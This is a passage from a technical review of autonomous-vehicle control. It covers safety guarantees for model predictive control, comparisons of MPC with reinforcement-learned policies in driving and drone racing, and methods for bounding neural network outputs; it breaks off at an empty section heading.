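The horizon must be at least 23 steps for M = 10 and at least 60 for M = 20. Sabaa and Emam used a horizon of 50 steps, which is enough if M is at most about 17. They assessed their controller by simulation and did not calculate such a bound.

This result does not guarantee feasibility. Without a terminal set, the most direct way to guarantee it is to show that every state within the limits has a permitted command that keeps the car within them. The lorry example fails this test because a car 10 m from the lorry at 20 m/s has not yet broken any constraint, but no command can stop it from doing so. Grüne notes that this property is generally very difficult to check, and that constructing limits that have it is even harder.

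### Other road users

The constraints can change from one step to the next, for example when a pedestrian steps off the kerb after the solver has finished its plan. *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments* (2020) assumes that there are states in which the car is safe whatever other road users do, and makes every plan end in one of them. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) makes a similar assumption. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) gives an example of such a state, a car that has stopped "in a suitable location".

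A car standing on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe. Engineers can't determine from the proof which places are "suitable", so they need a map and knowledge of the roads in the operational design domain.

The forecasts also have to be consistent over time. Suppose the software assumes a pedestrian moves at no more than 2 m/s, and the pedestrian starts running at 4 m/s. The next forecast will then include places that the last one ruled out. The shifted plan may pass through one of them, and the induction fails at that step. A more cautious forecast makes this less likely but blocks more of the road. If engineers assume that every pedestrian might sprint into the lane, the car may be unable to pass a busy pavement at a useful speed.

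*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) uses traffic law to limit its forecasts. Stochastic MPC satisfies its constraints with a chosen probability, which leaves the car room to move but does not guarantee recursive feasibility. The paper restores that guarantee with a fail-safe trajectory, a backup plan that always ends in a safe set. The backup allows for every movement that other vehicles can legally make. The paper states that the guarantee holds only if those vehicles obey the rules, so it does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

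### Disturbances and tubes

The proof so far assumes that the car arrives exactly where the model predicted. Wind, slopes, worn tyres and model errors all prevent this, so the shifted plan starts from the wrong place. Robust MPC restores the proof for disturbances up to a stated size. Its most common form is tube MPC.

Take a linear model, x(j+1) = A x(j) + B u(j) + w(j), where w is the disturbance. The solver plans as if w were zero and produces planned states x̄ and commands ū. The car then applies

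u = ū + K(x − x̄)

where K is a fixed gain that pulls the car back towards the plan. The deviation d = x − x̄ follows

d(j+1) = (A + BK) d(j) + w(j)

The plan no longer appears in this equation. If K makes the equation stable and w has a known bound, d stays in a fixed set that an engineer can compute before the car drives. Moving this set along the plan gives the tube. The solver uses tighter constraints that leave room for the tube at the road edge and enough steering for the correction.

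As a simplified example, suppose the correction removes a fifth of the sideways deviation in each 0.1 s step, and disturbances push the car by at most 3 cm per step. The deviation then never exceeds 3 / 0.2 = 15 cm. Without the correction, it could reach 1.5 m over 50 steps. A car with 0.93 m of free lane on each side would have to plan as if it had 0.78 m. If disturbances could reach 19 cm per step, the tube would extend 95 cm to each side, which is more than the free lane, and no plan would be feasible.

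The proof assumes a bound on w, which someone has to supply. Kong and colleagues measured an average error of 0.40 m after 0.8 s for the kinematic model, or about 5 cm per 0.1 s step if spread evenly. In the example above, that would mean a tube 25 cm wide on each side. But this figure is an average from a test track, and the proof needs the largest error on any road where the car will drive. The largest error in a set of recordings is only a lower limit on the error the proof needs.

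Bends raise a similar problem. The lane-keeping controller in *Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) allows for bounded disturbances and for a steering offset that it estimates as it drives, but its proof of recursive feasibility holds only while the road's curvature is constant. *A Safe Control Architecture Based on Robust Model Predictive Control* (2022) treats bends as one more disturbance with known upper and lower limits when it computes the terminal sets. This makes the end of each plan safe for any bend within those limits, but it also makes the terminal sets smaller.

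Sabaa and Emam's tests show how model errors can affect a controller without a tube. Their controller predicts with the kinematic bicycle model. On an S-shaped track, its typical offset was 0.47 m when the simulated car followed that model exactly, 0.52 m when they added slopes of up to 3 degrees, and 0.56 m when they gave the car tyres that slip. When the car with slipping tyres started at 8 m/s, both the controller and the learned policy they compared it with became unstable. The typical offset then far exceeded the optimisation problem's hard constraint of 5 m. MPC enforces such a constraint only on the car's predicted motion, so the real car can violate it when the prediction is wrong.

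### When the solver runs out of time

Nonlinear MPC also depends on a search that may not finish. Sabaa and Emam used IPOPT, a widely used general-purpose solver, and stopped it after at most 20 iterations to keep to their time limit of 100 ms per command. They ran the problem in two versions:

| Solve time | Interpreted code | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 117.6 ms | 16.3 ms |
| 95th percentile | 149.5 ms | 24.6 ms |
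| Longest | 164.5 ms | 30.6 ms |

The interpreted version's average solve time exceeded the limit, even with the cap on iterations. At 8 m/s, a car travels 1.3 m during the longest solve. The driving results come from this slower version, which was usable because a simulation can pause until each solve finishes. Sabaa and Emam ran the compiled version only to measure its speed. It solved the same problem about seven times faster, so reports that MPC is too slow for a car may reflect how it was programmed. The longest solve time they measured is still not an upper bound, because a sharp bend or an unusual starting state could need more iterations.

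This implementation does not guarantee an optimal solution, although Sabaa and Emam say the approach does. The equations of a turning car make the problem non-convex, so a plan can be better than all similar plans without being the best overall. Gadgil and Tomar list such local minima among the practical weaknesses of MPC. A solver that searches locally can stop at a local minimum, and one that stops after 20 iterations may not even reach one.

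The proof can still hold when the solver's plan is suboptimal. With a valid terminal set and an accurate model, the shifted version of the last plan is always feasible. The car uses that plan unless the solver finds one with a lower objective value in time. Either way, the objective value falls at every step.

This works only if the software checks what the solver returns. An interior-point solver such as IPOPT can pass through plans that violate the equations of motion before it reaches a solution. If it stops at one of these plans, the commands will not produce the planned states, which may be the only evidence that the plan avoids the lorry. To check a plan, the software runs the commands through the model once and looks for broken constraints. This takes little computation, 50 model steps in Sabaa and Emam's case.

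Gadgil and Tomar's program starts each search from the shifted plan, a technique called warm starting, which cut the average solve time from 124.4 to 90.6 ms in a separate comparison. But without a terminal set, the last step of the shifted plan is not guaranteed to be feasible, so the plan is not a proven fallback for the car. Gadgil and Tomar also mention shortening the horizon to save time, but a controller without terminal conditions depends on a long horizon for its stability.

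### Verifying the optimiser itself

Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, dropped the assumption that the solver finds the best plan and analysed the steps it actually takes. They chose gradient descent, one of the simplest optimisers. It starts with a plan z in which every command is zero, calculates how the cost changes with each command, and moves the whole plan a little way downhill:

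z(i+1) = z(i) − a ∇J(z(i))

Here a is the step size and ∇J is the gradient of the cost, the list of its slopes. After a fixed number of updates, the controller applies the first command in the plan, regardless of how good the plan is.

These updates have the same form as the equations for a moving vehicle, in which each state follows from the one before, so Le and colleagues combined the two into a single system. The vehicle moves for 0.1 s, the controller resets the plan to zero and runs the updates, and the vehicle moves again. They then computed an over-approximation of the reachable set, a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. They knew of no earlier reachability analysis of gradient-descent control for nonlinear systems.

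They tested the method on a planar quadrotor (a drone that moves only in a vertical plane) and a cartpole (a cart that balances a hinged pole). Both controllers had to bring the system to a small box around a target point within five seconds.

| | Planar quadrotor | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| Commands in each plan | 8 | 6 |
| Gradient updates per control step | 5 | 8 |
| Updates in 5 s | 250 | 400 |
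| Terms in the slope for the first command | 75 | 31,158, divided by a sum of 486 |
| Range of starting positions | square 0.02 mm wide | line 0.1 mm long |
| Computing time on one core | 71 minutes | 5 hours 26 minutes |

The formulas for the slopes are so long because each plan predicts several steps ahead. The position at the sixth step depends on the angle at the fifth, which depends on the fourth, and so on back through the plan. Differentiating this chain produces many terms, each containing products of sines, cosines and earlier commands. The method encloses these terms in Taylor models, which are polynomials with a bound on their error, and the error bounds grow with every operation.

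Most of the new work went into slowing that growth. A standard remedy, shrink wrapping, replaces a region that has a large error bound with a slightly bigger region that has none. It becomes very wasteful with many variables, so Le and colleagues applied it separately to the vehicle's state and to the plan. They also carried the errors in the predicted states forward as named variables so that some could cancel later. With both techniques, the computed regions stayed small enough to show that each vehicle reaches its box. Without shrink wrapping, the regions grew too large for the proof.

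The result holds even though the controller applies each command before the optimisation has finished and predicts in coarse time steps of 0.1 or 0.2 s while the simulated vehicle moves continuously. The textbook proof assumes that neither happens. The result also needs no terminal set. But it covers a very small range of starting states. For the quadrotor, covering one square centimetre of starting positions, with the drone always level and at rest, would take 250,000 runs, or about 34 years on a single core, if the square covered by each run could not be made larger.

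Le and colleagues built the method into Verisig, which some of the same researchers had used to verify the corridor car's neural network from a starting strip 20 cm wide. The vehicles and tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the results count against the common assumption that a controller is easier to verify because engineers wrote its equations. A network of that size computes its command in one pass through a few layers, whereas the optimiser predicts the vehicle's motion several steps ahead, differentiates the prediction and repeats the process five or eight times.

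The controllers were also simpler than those in most cars. Their cost function had no hard limits on the state, and each search started from zero, partly to make verification easier. Warm starting would make the previous plan part of the system's memory, which the analysis would have to track from one control step to the next. Le and colleagues leave solvers that use second derivatives, such as IPOPT, to future work. They recommend designing the controller with verification in mind, with shorter horizons and fewer updates.

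Textbook MPC has a proof, but a deployed nonlinear MPC often has only part of one. Clipping keeps the commands within their limits, as it does for a learned policy. To check the limits on where the car goes, a reviewer needs to see the terminal set, the assumed size of the disturbances, and the code that runs when the solver misses its deadline.

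## How do the two kinds of controller compare on the same driving task?

Even a complete safety guarantee does not establish how fast or how accurately a car will drive, so researchers test this by running a classical controller and a learned policy on the same task. In *Comparing Model-Based and Data-Driven Controllers for an Autonomous Vehicle Task*, Lopez Pulgarin, Irmak and colleagues (2018) found few such direct comparisons, especially for autonomous vehicles. They compared MPC with reinforcement learning on lane keeping, with the controller taking over once a human driver had left the lane or broken the speed limit.

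Later studies measure speed, tracking accuracy or safety, and a controller that does better on one measure can do worse on another. Many of them use racing, where lap times are easy to measure and small errors quickly lead to a crash.

### One cost function for both

In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) tested both controllers on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set time gap behind the one ahead. They gave both the same simple model and the same cost function, a weighted sum of the gap error, the commanded acceleration and the jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). For each test run, they also computed the best possible solution by optimising the whole run at once.

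The policy trained on gaps up to 5 m too long or too short. Within that range, its cost averaged 5.8% above the optimum over 75 starting conditions. A second test simulated another car cutting in, which left a gap 10 to 20 m too short. The policy's cost rose to 17.2% above the optimum, and the excess was larger for gaps further outside the training range. MPC with a 5 s horizon stayed within about 0.1% of the optimum in both tests, because it uses its model to compute a solution for each new situation and needs no training.

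The ranking reversed in favor of the learned policy when the model did not match the car. Lin and colleagues tested both controllers in a detailed simulation of a Toyota Prius, with a 0.2 s delay and limited engine power, while the car ahead followed standard test cycles. MPC's cost was 7.5% higher than the policy's in city driving, 22.2% higher in aggressive driving and 52.2% higher on the highway.

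The policy had a lower cost because it accelerated more smoothly, but it was not safer. In the aggressive cycle, its car came up to 2.2 m closer than the desired gap, compared with 1.2 m for MPC, and it also came closer than MPC's in the other two cycles. Lin and colleagues had left hard constraints out of both controllers because reinforcement learning could not guarantee them. That kept the comparison even, but it also removed one of the main reasons for using MPC.

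### Racing a drone

The best-designed comparison uses a drone. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, flew a small quadrotor through seven gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. They compared three controllers:

- Trajectory tracking computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to follow it moment by moment.
- Contouring control is a form of MPC that follows a path without a timetable. It weighs progress along the path against distance from it.
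- The learned policy is a network with two layers of 256 units. The team trained it with PPO to get closer to the next gate and avoid collisions.

Contouring control was a strong baseline, having beaten both a standard MPC tracker and a world-class human pilot in real flight in *Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021).

Song and colleagues built all three controllers using the same simple model of the drone, then tested them on that model, in a simulator with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The table gives the share of successful flights and the average lap time.

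| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

On the simple model, the learned policy was the slowest of the three controllers but the only one that always succeeded. Even this test included some unpredictability, since the team started the drone from 50 random positions, delayed its response by 40 ms and varied its thrust and drag. Trajectory tracking handled these variations worst because a time-optimal flight uses all the available thrust all the time, so a drone that drifts off the trajectory has none to spare for getting back.

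The classical methods were much more reliable when engineers slowed them down. In earlier work, a trajectory tracker that planned with less thrust than the drone could deliver completed every real flight, with a lap time of 6.12 s. Romero and colleagues flew contouring control robustly at 5.8 s. These laps are 14% and 8% slower than the learned policy's, but the learned policy failed on about one real flight in seven. A road car rarely needs the last 14% of its speed, so the slower flights are closer to how an engineer would use a classical controller in traffic. A proper safety comparison would run all three controllers at the same lap time and count the crashes.

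### A better optimiser or a better objective?

Song and colleagues then tested whether the policy succeeded because reinforcement learning found better solutions to the same problem or because it solved a better problem.

The first policy was trained with reinforcement learning to minimise the cost that MPC uses for trajectory tracking, a penalty on squared deviations from the planned flight. MPC tracked the trajectory more closely and with less variation between flights, so reinforcement learning was the weaker optimiser. Both controllers matched the optimal lap time of 4.9 s on the simple model, and both failed in the realistic simulator.

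Song and colleagues next kept the learning algorithm and changed the objective. They trained one policy to track the trajectory and another to make progress towards the gates, both without domain randomization. In the realistic simulator, the tracking policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate. They concluded that reinforcement learning performs better because it "optimizes a better objective".

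Their progress reward at step k is

r(k) = |g − p(k−1)| − |g − p(k)| − 0.01 |ω|

where g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. The first two terms add up to the distance gained towards the gate, and the last discourages violent turning. A collision costs 10 and finishing the race earns 10.

Suppose the battery weakens and the drone, flying at 20 m/s, falls 0.1 s behind schedule. Its reference point is now 2 m ahead, perhaps already round the next bend. That gap adds to the tracking cost, and the quickest way to reduce it may be to cut the corner and hit the gate. The progress reward has no schedule, so the best action for a late drone is to fly to the gate from wherever it is. The collision penalty also encourages it to keep clear of the gate's edges, and the progress policy did fly closer to the centre.

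Contouring control also has no schedule, but its objective is still a substitute for lap time, as *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021) notes for race cars. Engineers must tune the objective's weights until it produces fast laps. Minimising time directly would take less tuning, but the problem would be much harder to solve while driving.

Song and colleagues did not run MPC on the progress reward, which they say classical methods cannot optimise because it is nonconvex. Their result therefore shows that the objective matters, but not that a classical controller would still lose if its problem were better specified.

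*MPCC++* (2024), which shares authors with the 2023 study, improves the classical controller. It adds two safety constraints to contouring control. One keeps the drone within the track, and the other, a terminal set, provides recursive feasibility. The paper also corrects the drone model for effects such as aerodynamic forces and tunes the controller with an automatic search. The resulting controller matched the best learned policy's lap times and completed every real-world flight.

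The older contouring controller had no systematic protection against hitting gates, whereas the learned policy was penalized for every collision. At least part of the gap in 2023 therefore probably came from this omission, which engineers could fix. This supports Song and colleagues' emphasis on the objective but weakens the case that a fast and reliable controller has to be learned.

### Lap times on small cars

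On small racing cars, the results have gone both ways. Evans and colleagues ran four methods in simulation on scaled-down Formula 1 circuits. The fastest was a racing line, planned in advance, that the car followed with pure pursuit. Average lap times in seconds were:

| Circuit | Planned line and pure pursuit | Contouring MPC | Follow-the-gap | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 16.79 | 16.87 | 19.10 | 19.94 |
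| Spain | 35.92 | 39.13 | 45.78 | 46.37 |
| Great Britain | 31.24 | 35.40 | 39.34 | 40.22 |
| Monaco | 28.08 | 31.53 | 34.99 | 34.93 |

Follow-the-gap is a simple rule that needs no map or training. It steers towards the middle of the widest gap in the lidar scan, driving at 5 m/s when the steering angle is small and 3 m/s when it is large. It still beat the network on three of the four circuits.

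The two fastest methods had a map and the car's exact position from the simulator, while the network had only lidar scans and the car's speed. The network also had far less training than Czechmanowski and colleagues' policy, and it was rewarded for copying the pure pursuit planner's commands, so driving faster than that planner would have added little to its reward.

The lap times cover only completed laps, so a crash does not make a method look slower. In separate tests of the networks, the ones trained with a progress reward again did worst. Some of those rewarded for speed along the track and for staying near its centre completed about 80% of laps. Networks that imitated the classical planner did best, and those trained on the Monaco circuit completed every lap on all four circuits.

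How often the classical methods completed a lap depended on how accurate their position data was. With the exact position, the pure pursuit planner completed every lap in many settings, even when it updated its commands less often. It completed far fewer with a rough position estimate from the lidar, especially at high friction values, where it drives faster. Contouring MPC was even more sensitive to position error. On the Austrian circuit with estimated positions, it completed laps only at friction coefficients up to 0.6. Its 16.87 s lap in the table comes from a test with the exact position and a friction coefficient of 0.9.

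Czechmanowski and colleagues compared an MPC controller with a learned policy on a real car, about one-eighth scale, on an L-shaped track 17 m long and 1 m wide. The MPC controller used the same vehicle model as the policy's training simulator and an objective close to the policy's reward, and the team compensated for its computing delay. The third competitor was a human driver who had finished fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars. After the driver had practiced for two hours, each competitor drove 20 laps.

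| | Fastest lap | Average lap | Time-weighted distance off the track, per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.561 s | 5.768 s | 0.00216 m·s |
| MPC | 5.639 s | 5.804 s | 0.00083 m·s |
| Human | 5.847 s | 5.939 s | 0.01970 m·s |

The last column is the distance beyond the track edge multiplied by the time spent there. The policy's figure is equivalent to running 2 cm over the edge for about a tenth of a second on each lap, which is small but 2.6 times the MPC controller's figure.

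The policy's fastest lap was 0.078 s (1.4%) faster than MPC's. Their average lap times differed by only 0.036 s, which could easily be chance given 20 laps each and standard deviations of 0.10 s for the policy and 0.17 s for MPC. On this evidence, the two were about equally fast on average, but MPC stayed on the track better.

Small changes to the policy affected performance much more than the choice between a policy and MPC. When Czechmanowski and colleagues left the lag of the steering and motor out of the simulator, the resulting policy's best lap took 6.430 s, slower than both MPC and the human. Another version commanded the wheel speed directly instead of its rate of change. It performed about as well in simulation, but on the real car it often ran more than 20 cm off the track and could not complete ten laps without crashing.

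### Tracking accuracy and seeing ahead

Sabaa and Emam compared how closely four controllers kept a simulated electric car to a given path. Their main measure is the root-mean-square offset. To calculate it, they square the car's distance from the path at each moment, average the squares and take the square root, so large errors count more than small ones. The figures below are in metres.

| Test | Learned policy (PPO) | MPC | State feedback | Stanley |
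|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped track, one start | 0.314 | 0.474 | 1.155 | 1.666 |
| S-shaped track, 30 starts | 0.387 | 0.520 | 1.337 | 1.713 |
| Standard lane change | 0.197 | 0.112 | 0.198 | 0.124 |
| Chicane | 0.189 | 0.135 | 0.451 | 0.141 |
| 30 random tracks | 0.256 | 0.163 | 0.375 | 0.304 |

The learned policy is the most accurate controller on the S-shaped track, where it did nearly all its training. MPC is more accurate than the policy on every other track, and even the Stanley law beats the policy on the lane change and the chicane. Sabaa and Emam acknowledge this and claim only that the policy can handle new tracks without failing. The pattern resembles Lin and colleagues' result, although here the new tracks had gentler bends, so the policy's absolute error did not grow.

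Part of the policy's lead on the S-shaped track comes from information about the road ahead. MPC predicts 5 s ahead, so it takes account of bends before the car reaches them. The first version of the policy had information only about the road at the car's current position, and its offset was 0.459 m, about the same as MPC's. Sabaa and Emam then added the curvature and target speed at points 5, 15 and 30 m ahead, which cut the offset to 0.310 m. The final version, with an added reward for saving energy, had an offset of 0.314 m.

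The Stanley and state-feedback controllers had no such preview and used only the curvature at the car's position. Because the car's steering was slow and some bends were as tight as 9 m in radius, they were bound to steer late. Their poor results were therefore due to missing information as well as their steering laws.

MPC's 0.474 m also depends on its weights, which Sabaa and Emam had set by a common rule of thumb. When they tried 30 other combinations, the most accurate one gave 0.309 m, slightly better than the policy, and the car used about a fifth less energy than with the policy. Choosing the best of 30 on the test track favours MPC, but the policy was also trained there. When both controllers are fitted to the track, they are about equally accurate.

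Sabaa and Emam also compared the controllers on a car model with slipping tyres. The policy scored 0.473 m without adjustment and 0.273 m after another 100,000 training steps on the new model. MPC, whose prediction model still left out tyre slip, scored 0.560 m. A linear-quadratic regulator, a classical feedback law that they designed for the slipping tyres, scored 0.438 m. The fairest comparison for the retrained policy would have been an MPC controller that used the new model.

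In the 30 runs from different starts, the policy and MPC never failed, while state feedback failed five times and Stanley four. However, Sabaa and Emam count a run as a failure only if the car strays 4.9 m from the path. That is more than the width of a traffic lane, so a car could drive into oncoming traffic without the run counting as a failure.

### Recovering from a skid

In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) tested how well controllers recover from a skid. Each run begins with the car already out of control, as it might be after hitting ice, and the controller has to straighten it without leaving the lane. The skid is described mainly by the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it is moving, and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car spins. A run succeeds if the car gets its sideslip angle below about 4 degrees, almost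 stops spinning and lines up with the road, while staying within 1.1 m of the centreline.

The team first trained a policy to race on a slippery track, where it learned to drift through corners because that was fastest. They then continued its training on recovery. In simulation, they ran it from 294 starting states alongside a Stanley controller, an MPC controller and several other policies:

| Controller | States recovered, of 294 |
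|---|---|
| Stanley | 38 |
| MPC | 43 |
| Policy trained only on recovery | 94 |
| Policy trained only on racing | 95 |
| Policy trained on racing, then recovery | 109 |

The policy's 37% recovery rate (109 recoveries) depends on the range of states tested. Ilie and colleagues widened that range until no controller could recover from the most extreme states, so the rate does not estimate the share of skidding cars the policy would save. The ranking of the controllers is more informative than the percentage.

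A controller with a better total can still fail where the one it replaces succeeded, which matters when replacing a controller in a real car. The best policy recovered from 37 of the 38 states that Stanley recovered from. MPC recovered from 34 of them and from nine others, so replacing Stanley with MPC would have gained nine recoveries and lost four.

The classical controllers had serious handicaps. Stanley only steers, so the team had it hold the car's initial speed, and it could not slow down during a skid. The MPC controller used a simplified tyre model because the full one was too complex to solve in real time. Its objective function also penalised sideways motion, which an expert driver would sometimes use to regain control. Ilie and colleagues say they do not claim to beat the best MPC designed for drifting. Their comparison between learned policies is stronger because the policies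 share the same simulator and inputs. Training on a wider range of skids without racing first gave only 87 or 92 recoveries, so the racing experience seems to have helped.

On a real one-tenth-scale car, the team compared the best policy with Stanley but did not run MPC. They used a recorded series of commands to put the car into three kinds of skid and collected 179 valid runs.

| Skid | Stanley | Learned policy |
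|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Medium | 4 of 30 | 28 of 29 |
| Hard | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

These differences are far too large to be chance, and they show that the policy's skill carried over from the simulator to a real car. But they leave unclear how much of the advantage comes from learning, because a classical controller that could brake and drift might have recovered from many of the same skids.

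### What makes a comparison unfair

In each of these studies, the researchers decided how much work to put into each controller. Song and colleagues needed an expert to tune their contouring controller at the track, while their policy flew on the real drone without adjustment. That is an advantage of the policy, but part of the work had moved to measuring the drone, building the simulator and designing the reward. Lin and colleagues trained their policy three times and kept the best one. Most of these teams were also presenting a new learned policy, and people tend to spend more time improving their own method than its rivals.

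A single setting can reverse the result. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning had a cost 2.6% above the optimum. MPC's cost was 2.2% above the optimum with a 2.8 s horizon, but 1,370% above it with a 2.7 s horizon. A comparison that used only the shorter horizon would have strongly favored reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues suggest that the shape of their cost function caused the jump, since the change was much smoother with a squared cost.

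The solver affects the offset as well as the computation time. The interpreted and compiled versions of Sabaa and Emam's MPC gave offsets of 0.474 m and 0.453 m, which they attribute to solver tolerance. The difference is small, but it is about an eighth of the gap between MPC and the policy.

Results from simulation also depend on the simulated car. In *CAPE*, Ali, Arrafi and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive MPC controller with three vehicle models that neural networks had learned from the same data. With the same controller settings, the lap times were 5.82 s, 8.80 s and 12.99 s. They used each model both to simulate the car and to make the controller's predictions, so the times reflect both roles. Two teams could test the same pair of controllers in different simulators and disagree about which is faster.

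Another weakness the physical tests share is that cameras around the room gave the controller the vehicle's almost exact position. Song and colleagues used 36 cameras, which measured the drone's position 400 times a second. Their policy beat three champion pilots in races and flew closer to the edges of the gates than the pilots did. The team attributes this partly to the accurate position data. A policy trained with near-perfect measurements can learn to leave very little margin, which may be too small for a car that locates itself with its own sensors.

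Sabaa and Emam tested their policy with random errors added to its inputs. With errors of 2% of each input's range, the level used in training, the offset rose from 0.314 m to 0.369 m. At 5% it was 1.549 m. They say 5% is worse than typical sensors, but they also put the error of precise satellite positioning at about 3.6% of the range. That is above the training level and between 2% and 5%, where the policy's accuracy drops sharply.

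### From the track to traffic

These experiments involve very little driving. Czechmanowski and colleagues' 20 laps total 340 m for each competitor, and Sabaa and Emam's 30 runs on the S-shaped track total less than 1.6 km. Driving such distances without failure is very weak evidence about events that a good driver meets once in many thousands of kilometres.

Racing also rewards more risk than a road car should take. A faster lap is worth an occasional crash when the car is one-tenth scale and has nobody in it. Any controller, classical or learned, has little room to correct an error when it drives at the limit of grip. A car on a public road can avoid most of that risk by slowing down, and differences in lap time then no longer matter.

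For rare events, results from outside the training conditions are more useful, and they are mixed. Lin and colleagues' policy got worse when a car cut in closer than anything in its training. Ilie and colleagues trained their policy to recover from sideslip angles of up to 20 degrees, but it also recovered from many of the harder skids in tests that went up to about 80 degrees, probably because it had already learned from racing how the car behaves when the tyres slide. The range of starting conditions in training is therefore a poor guide on its own to where a policy will fail.

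MPC's weakness is that its model can be inaccurate, but engineers can look for what the model leaves out before the car drives, for example by comparing the model's predictions with recorded data. It is harder to list everything missing from a learned policy's training.

Only one of the six main comparisons, Lin and colleagues' cruise control test, included another road user, a single car ahead in the same lane. None included a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a car running a red light, so they provide no evidence about which kind of controller would hit someone less often.

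## Can the output of a policy network be bounded for every input in a range?

A trained network is a fixed formula, so software can check its output for every input in a range at once, while a test drive checks only one situation at a time. For example, the software might check that the network commands braking whenever the gap to the car ahead is between 0 and 10 m and the speed is at most 30 m/s.

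Clipping already keeps every command within fixed limits, so the conditions worth verifying are those that relate the output to the input. An engineer can verify such a condition by hand for pure pursuit, because the steering angle increases steadily with the angle α to the goal point, so its largest value is at one end of the range of α. With a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a lookahead of 10 m, a goal point within 0.1 radians of straight ahead never produces more than 3.2 degrees of steering. A network's output can rise and fall many times between the ends of a range, so testing a million inputs may reveal a violation but cannot prove that none exists.

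### Interval bounds

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the nonlinear function in each unit. It replaces negative numbers with zero: relu(z) = max(0, z).

Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, one layer at a time. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

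Interval arithmetic can overestimate the range of a network's output because it treats units as independent even when they depend on the same input. For example, in the two-unit network y = relu(x) + relu(−x), with x between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. The true range is 0 to 1, because at least one of the units is always zero.

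Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit is zero and the second lies between 0 and 1. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is zero and the first lies between 0 and 1. The output bound on both halves is therefore 0 to 1, which is the true range.

### Linear relaxation

A method called CROWN keeps track of the dependence on x by bounding each unit with straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. The graph of relu(z) bends at zero. Between l and u, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) lies on or above this graph, and the line az lies on or below it for any slope a from 0 to 1.

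In the example, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When we add them, x cancels and the upper bound is 1. With equal slopes for the lower lines, x cancels again and the lower bound is 0, so the method finds the exact range without splitting. With slopes of 1 and 0, the lower bound would be −1. Because the bound depends on the slopes, newer versions of the method search for good ones.

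In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight, until only the network's inputs are left. This gives one linear function below the output and one above it, and it is easy to find the lowest or highest value of a linear function over a box of inputs.

Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough. Consider the network y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), whose output rises with x and levels off at 0.5, like a simple brake command. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1.

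| Method | relu(x) + relu(−x) | relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Intervals, split at x = 0 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 |
| Best straight lines | 0 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| Best straight lines, split at x = 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

Without a split, the upper bound of 0.75 does not settle the question, because the true maximum could be above or below 0.6. Combining straight-line bounds with one split proves the property.

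### Exact methods and branch and bound

Exact methods treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases, "off" (output zero) and "on" (output equal to input). Mixed-integer programming writes the choice as a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For a unit with input z and output y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

When b = 0, the constraints force y to be 0, and when b = 1, they force y to equal z. A solver can then compute the network's true maximum over the range.

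A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for an input in the range that violates the condition. The solver fixes some units as on or off, checks whether the remaining linear constraints have a solution, and backtracks if they do not. If it finds such an input, it returns SAT and gives the input as a counterexample. If it rules out every combination, it returns UNSAT, which proves that the condition holds throughout the range.

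The number of combinations of on and off units doubles with each unit that can switch. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, but many units stay on or stay off over the whole input range and don't add to the count. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that SMT and mixed-integer methods typically scale poorly because they make little use of the parallel computing power of graphics processors.

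Branch and bound first computes straight-line bounds, which are quick to compute, for the whole input range. If these bounds neither prove nor disprove the condition, the method splits the range and computes new bounds for each part. It drops the parts where the bounds prove the condition and splits the others again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

Splitting the input ranges works well when there are only a few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for 305 inputs gives more than 10⁹¹. For networks with many inputs, the program usually splits instead on whether a unit is on or off.

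A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Verifiers that use only intervals and straight lines are sound but incomplete, as the brake example shows. Exact methods are both sound and complete for ReLU networks, and so is branch and bound if it can keep splitting until every unit is fixed. These terms describe the mathematical method, so the software that implements it can still contain bugs.

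### How large a network can the tools handle?

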